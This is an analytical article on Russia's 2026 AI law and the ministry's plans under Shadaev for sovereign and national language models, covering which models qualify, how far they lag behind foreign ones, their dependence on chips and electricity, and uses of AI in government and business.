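Natalya Kasperskaya, president of the software company InfoWatch and a prominent lobbyist for the Russian IT industry, attacked the bill on her Telegram channel. She called it "overly declarative", said it gave the government too much authority, and accused its authors of "fundamentally ignoring security issues". She said it contained almost no protection for citizens' rights, including privacy, the right to know when AI is in use, the right to refuse it, and the right not to have their legal status decided by machines alone. She also argued that the law would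 entrench the monopoly of Sberbank and Yandex, and predicted that it would cause the domestic AI industry to collapse.

She slightly overstates her case on security. Developers of sovereign and national models must take measures to keep them secure, set rules for operating them and keep technical documentation good enough for others to assess the risks. But the law does not specify the security measures, and these duties apply only to developers with one of the two statuses, so a company can avoid them by not applying. That is odd for a law whose stated aims include protecting people's safety.

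Her complaint about citizens' rights is the strongest. The March draft would have required operators to tell people that they were dealing with an AI, and divided responsibility among developers, operators and users. The final law has no detailed rules on liability. A patient harmed by a hospital's AI system would have to rely on general civil law, which was not written with such systems in mind. The council was right to defend civil law against a badly drafted exception, but the drafters could have rewritten the liability rules to fit the Civil Code instead of taking the quicker course of deleting them.

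Whether the charge of monopoly proves right depends on decisions not yet made. Training a sovereign model from scratch takes far more money and computing power than most Russian companies have, and a tax deduction of 20 billion roubles is worth most to a company with a very large tax bill. Both favour Sberbank and Yandex. The national category, however, helps smaller developers by letting them start from a free foreign model. In August CNews reported on the proposed criteria for national status and concluded that far from every AI company would qualify. If the criteria are narrow, Kasperskaya will have been largely right about competition, though the industry would still be unlikely to collapse while companies can use foreign models outside the reserved fields.

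The ministry is now writing these detailed rules. In October, Bobrov reported in *Закон для нейросети* (2026) that the ministry was preparing six government resolutions. On 27 November it presented a package on large foundation models, drafted with the industry, according to Vedomosti's *Минцифры разработало правила для развития ИИ* (2026). An expert interviewed for Business FM's *Эксперт о новых правилах развития ИИ в РФ* (2026) thought the paperwork could slow Russian models down, nearly the opposite of Kasperskaya's worry about security.

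Bobrov also describes a separate expert bill "on the safe use of artificial intelligence systems". It would add requirements for the makers and operators of AI, protect users, and set rules on who is responsible when a neural network makes a mistake. Grigorenko's office had put the question of responsibility on its own list in February.

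## Shadaev's plan for Russian-made AI models

Shadaev set out his plans for Russian AI at two industry conferences in 2026, CNews FORUM on November 12 and TAdviser SummIT on November 26. CNews titled its transcript of his remarks at the first "Russia must remain in the race of large models". He wants several Russian companies to compete in that race, with schools, hospitals, government offices and operators of critical information infrastructure as their customers. His ministry is drafting the detailed rules under the AI law, so his remarks are a fair guide to what it will propose.

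### At least two sovereign models

Shadaev told the TAdviser audience that the sovereign category would have "several vendors, several models," which would ensure competition, according to RT's *Глава Минцифры* (2026). When the moderator asked how many, he said at least two and probably more. He expected many more national models, which may contain foreign open-source parts.

News agencies reported the timing differently. According to Interfax's *Шадаев ожидает регистрации весной минимум двух суверенных моделей ИИ* (2026), Shadaev expects at least two sovereign models and several national ones to be registered in spring 2027. Inforos's *Шадаев* (2026), which cites the state agency TASS, reports only that the first candidates may come forward that spring. The TASS version is more plausible, because the relevant rules take effect only in March and the ministry presented its draft package a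 day after the speech.

Shadaev also said the ministry always wants more products in its registers, for the sake of competition. But the number of entries is a poor measure of competition, because ten national models could all start from the same Chinese one. A school choosing among them would mostly be comparing prices and customer service.

### Required or preferred

Reports of the TAdviser speech differ on how strongly Shadaev would favour Russian models. The business magazine Profile, in *Шадаев* (2026), wrote that Russian models should have priority in the four fields. The Turkish news site Haberler, in *Rusya Bakanı Şadayev eğitim ve sağlıkta yerli yapay zekayı zorunlu kılmak istiyor* (2026), reported that he wants to make them compulsory while allowing foreign open-source models.

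A fuller account, SecurityLab's *Российский ИИ по обязанности* (2026), explains the difference. Officials chose the four priority fields at a strategy session on AI with the prime minister. Within those fields, the ministry favours mandatory use of sovereign or national models, with some exceptions. SecurityLab paraphrases Shadaev, so he may not have used the word "mandatory", but the position is clearly stronger than a preference. The government will make the decision. Some participants in the session wanted to allow only sovereign models, while others wanted to let organisations install open models and train them further.

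Shadaev's proposal falls between the two. An organisation that uses a sovereign model could also run an open foreign model on the same tasks. Users would see where the foreign model does better, and Russian developers would have a reason to improve the software around their own models. This is a sensible safeguard, since people in the industry had already warned that too much protection would weaken the incentive to improve. But a hospital could pay for a Russian model, do its real work on a free Chinese one and still comply. It would then be subsidising the Russian developer from its own budget while depending on foreign technology as much as before.

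Large companies object that free open models are sometimes better than Russian ones. Shadaev replied that developers need customers and income before they can invest in better models, a standard argument for protecting a young industry. He also argued that programmers can substantially rework open-source software, whereas some components of an open AI model, or information about it, remain closed. This is a fair point, but it applies equally to a national model built on a Chinese one, and the ministry would accept national models in all four fields.

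The list of fields had changed since September. Grigorenko, then deputy prime minister, told the Eastern Economic Forum that Russian AI should have priority in security, elections, public administration and education. SecurityLab's *Российский ИИ хотят сделать приоритетным для выборов, госуправления и школ* (2026) cites a Kommersant source who said the education rule would cover only schools and preschools, and the government would apply the policy through procurement. Organisations could still use foreign systems during the law's transition period, but would lose access to state support and tax breaks for AI. People working in education objected that pupils need the advanced tools industry uses, most of which are foreign.

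By November, health and critical information infrastructure had replaced security and elections on the list. Adding critical infrastructure is the bigger change, because some of its operators are private companies. Public procurement rules wouldn't cover all of them, so the government would need to impose a requirement directly.

### GigaChat and Alice AI under the law

The state-run bank Sber develops GigaChat, and the search company Yandex develops Alice AI. If both companies pass the ownership test and keep users' data in Russia, the models' legal status depends mainly on how the companies made them.

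A developer can train a model from random weights (parameters) and pay for all of the training, or continue from another company's finished weights. In documentation quoted by bne IntelliNews, Yandex acknowledges that it started Alice AI from the weights of Qwen3-235B, a model by the Chinese company Alibaba. Training took "an order of magnitude less time" than it would have from random weights.

This rules out sovereign status, because Yandex cannot reproduce Alibaba's training. National status fits better, provided that Qwen's licence meets the law's open-source condition and Yandex determines the model's essential characteristics. Yandex could cite all the training it did afterwards. An examiner might answer that if the Chinese weights cut training time to about a tenth, Alibaba did most of the work. The detailed criteria will have to specify which counts for more.

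GigaChat has a stronger claim to sovereign status. The exiled newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe tested five Russian models and concluded that only GigaChat was not based on Qwen. T-Bank built T-Pro 2.0 on Qwen3-32B, and the mobile operator MTS built Cotype on Qwen-2.5-32B. The newspaper also classed BerryLM, from the online retailer Wildberries, as Qwen-based.

Sber's developers did admit that another Chinese model, DeepSeek V3, had "inspired" GigaChat. If they borrowed only the published design and trained their own weights from a random start, Sber could repeat the process and GigaChat would probably count as sovereign. If they used DeepSeek's weights, it would be a national model at best. Shadaev described a sovereign model more strictly, as one made entirely with domestic technology and without borrowed components. Taken literally, this might exclude even a borrowed design, but then hardly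 any language model would qualify, since developers everywhere use each other's published research.

GigaChat is therefore the only obvious candidate among the five, but Shadaev has promised at least two sovereign models from competing companies, so another developer would have to train one from scratch. The law's low size threshold makes this easier, because a company could register a fairly small model of its own and keep selling a larger one based on Qwen. This would fulfil his forecast but do little to keep Russia competitive in AI.

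### How far behind Russian models are

Shadaev told the TAdviser audience that the ministry put the gap with the leading models at "6–8 months", a figure that Prime's *Глава Минцифры оценил базовый функционал российских ИИ-моделей* (2026) quotes. Two weeks earlier his estimate had been wider. Sber managers German Gref (Life.ru's *Греф*, 2026) and Anton Frolov (Vesti's *В Сбербанке сообщили о темпах и основных векторах развития ИИ-моделей в России*, 2026) had also given figures that autumn.

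| Date in 2026 | Who | Compared with | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September | Gref, head of Sber | Chinese models | About 6 months |
| 9 October | Frolov, head of generative AI at Sber | Chinese models | About 6 months |
| 9 October | Frolov | Top American models | About 12 months |
| 12 November | Shadaev | Leading models | 6–12 months |
| 26 November | Shadaev | Leading models | 6–8 months |

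His later figure is close to Sber's estimate for Chinese models but too low for American ones if Frolov is right. Sber sells GigaChat and has an incentive to understate the gap, so its estimate of twelve months is probably not too high. The earlier range of 6–12 months, which CNews and Profile's *Шадаев заявил о "супердинамике" внедрения ИИ в России* (2026) both reported, fits the evidence better, though all these figures are rough judgments.

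Shadaev also said that although some people need a great deal from AI, Russian models meet the market's expectations for basic functions. Novaya Gazeta Europe's tests contradict this at least for GigaChat, which failed to solve what bne IntelliNews calls "rather basic tasks". One newspaper's tests are limited evidence about a model with many uses, and Sber had four months to improve it before Shadaev spoke. Still, the result is awkward for the plan because GigaChat, the model that performed worse, had the best claim to sovereign status.

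Measuring the lag in months also fails to show that models built on Qwen depend on Alibaba. Their lag stays small as long as Alibaba keeps publishing good weights for free. If it stopped, Russian developers would have to pay for all of the training themselves.

### Chips, money and electricity

When presenting the AI law, Sergey Boyarsky, who chairs the Duma's information policy committee, said the three countries in the AI race were China, the United States and Russia. The spending figures make Russia's inclusion hard to accept. According to bne IntelliNews, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta expected to invest $635–665 billion in 2026, and perhaps as much as $725 billion. All Russian companies together had $1.5–2.5 billion for AI hardware.

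The comparison is uneven because the American figure covers all capital spending and the Russian one only AI equipment. But even if the four companies spent a tenth of that on AI hardware, they would still spend about 25 times as much as Russia.

Sanctions have also cut Russian companies off from Nvidia's leading AI chips. The companies relied for years on unofficial imports, which fell from thousands of servers in 2024 to dozens in 2026, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe. Nvidia can now use network delays to work out which country a chip is running in, and block the chip. Chinese manufacturers also make AI chips, but they serve domestic customers first, and Russian buyers can wait for years. Russia's own Baikal accelerators should arrive around 2029 or 2030, but they already lag behind Nvidia's current products.

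More chips alone would not solve the problem. One American data centre, xAI's site outside Memphis, runs at 1.3 gigawatts, while all of Russia's data centres have a combined capacity of 1.2–1.7 gigawatts. Most Russian AI developers are based in or around Moscow, where electricity companies lack capacity and so are refusing to connect new data centres.

English readers get many of these numbers from a single critical article, but Russian companies agree about the cause. Frolov blamed the lag mainly on access to advanced chips. Yandex's director of AI development warned in September that unequal access to computing power would make Russia fall behind. Business FM's *Директор по развитию ИИ в «Яндексе»* (2026) reported that participants at the same security conference expected the gap to grow. Gref thought the gap with China might simply persist.

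A company can stay only months behind the leaders with so little hardware because it costs less to follow them than to lead. Frolov said the delay lets Sber optimise its work and spend far less than they do. This approach works well for catching up on what others have done, but it is a weaker basis for the race Shadaev describes, because a company that relies on it will always be some months behind.

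Shadaev acknowledged part of the problem, saying that Russian data centres were already heavily used and that work on new capacity had to speed up, according to Prime's *Шадаев назвал одну из главных задач развития ИИ в России* (2026). His own goals will increase demand, because every school or hospital that adopts a Russian model needs computing power to run it, and developers need the same scarce chips to train the next one. A mandate would bring in money for training, but running the models would also use some of the hardware that the money was meant to pay for.

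### Agents, code and citizens' appeals

At TAdviser SummIT, Shadaev called mass adoption of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step jobs with little supervision, the first task for AI in Russia. He said the economy was becoming "agentic" and that small and medium-sized businesses should use AI actively. To do so, he said, they needed simple, well-configured services that were ready to use.

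Officials had been discussing ways to pay for this since at least September. They considered cutting a small company's tax when it bought an AI product, giving the developer a subsidy equal to the price of a product supplied to a small business, reducing VAT on AI services, and exempting data centres from property tax. They had not decided on any of these by early September. A full-price subsidy would get AI into many small firms quickly, but it would give them little reason to care whether the product was any good.

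Software companies need less help adopting AI. Shadaev told CNews FORUM that his ministry had set up a council to develop common methods for writing software with AI. He thought Russia could become a world leader in this because it has so much foreign software to replace. But companies were still mostly learning the technology, building prototypes and solving separate tasks. They were not yet producing the large corporate systems Russia needs, which helps explain why applications to the software register had not surged.

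He also said that Russian models did not have a large share of this work. Programmers use foreign online services and open models. The ministry is considering incentives for companies to switch to domestic models, but it will not keep their products out of the register if they don't switch. In this market, he prefers incentives to the compulsion his ministry favours in schools and hospitals. Programmers have high standards and can easily compare tools, so their choices are a better test of Russian models than sales to organisations that have to buy them.

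Shadaev described the government's own use of AI at AI Journey, a conference at Sber's headquarters. He said that 700,000 to 800,000 appeals a month arrived through a "single window" and that AI analysed all of them and picked out good suggestions, as quoted in Prime's *В Минцифры рассказали об обработке обращений россиян с помощью ИИ* (2026). That is more than ten times Dobrodel's monthly average. No staff could read so many messages closely for patterns, so this is a natural use for a language model.

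His statement is narrower than Prime's headline, which refers to "processing" appeals with AI. He described analysis, and did not say that AI decides cases or writes the replies. The difference matters because an official may miss a good suggestion if the software overlooks it, but a resident may be left without heating if the software wrongly closes a complaint.

### The risks he discussed

Shadaev's warnings that November were mostly about cost and security. He told software companies to watch how much they really spend on tokens, the small units of text by which AI services charge, and to consider how secure their products are when foreign models write most of the code. The security concern is reasonable, because a programmer who accepts thousands of lines from a model may not notice a flaw in them, though Russian models can make the same mistakes. The register would be an obvious place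 to check for such flaws without banning any particular tool.

At TAdviser SummIT he named the protection of national infrastructure as a priority. He said that "effectively no one is protected" and that organisations should therefore design their systems to contain an attack, isolate the affected parts and recover quickly. He did not limit this advice to attacks that use AI. At CNews FORUM he also spoke about fighting fraud.

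Prime's and SecurityLab's reports on Shadaev's TAdviser speech do not mention deepfakes, mistaken decisions by public bodies or loss of human control over AI. These news items are too short to conclude from them that he has no view on these risks.
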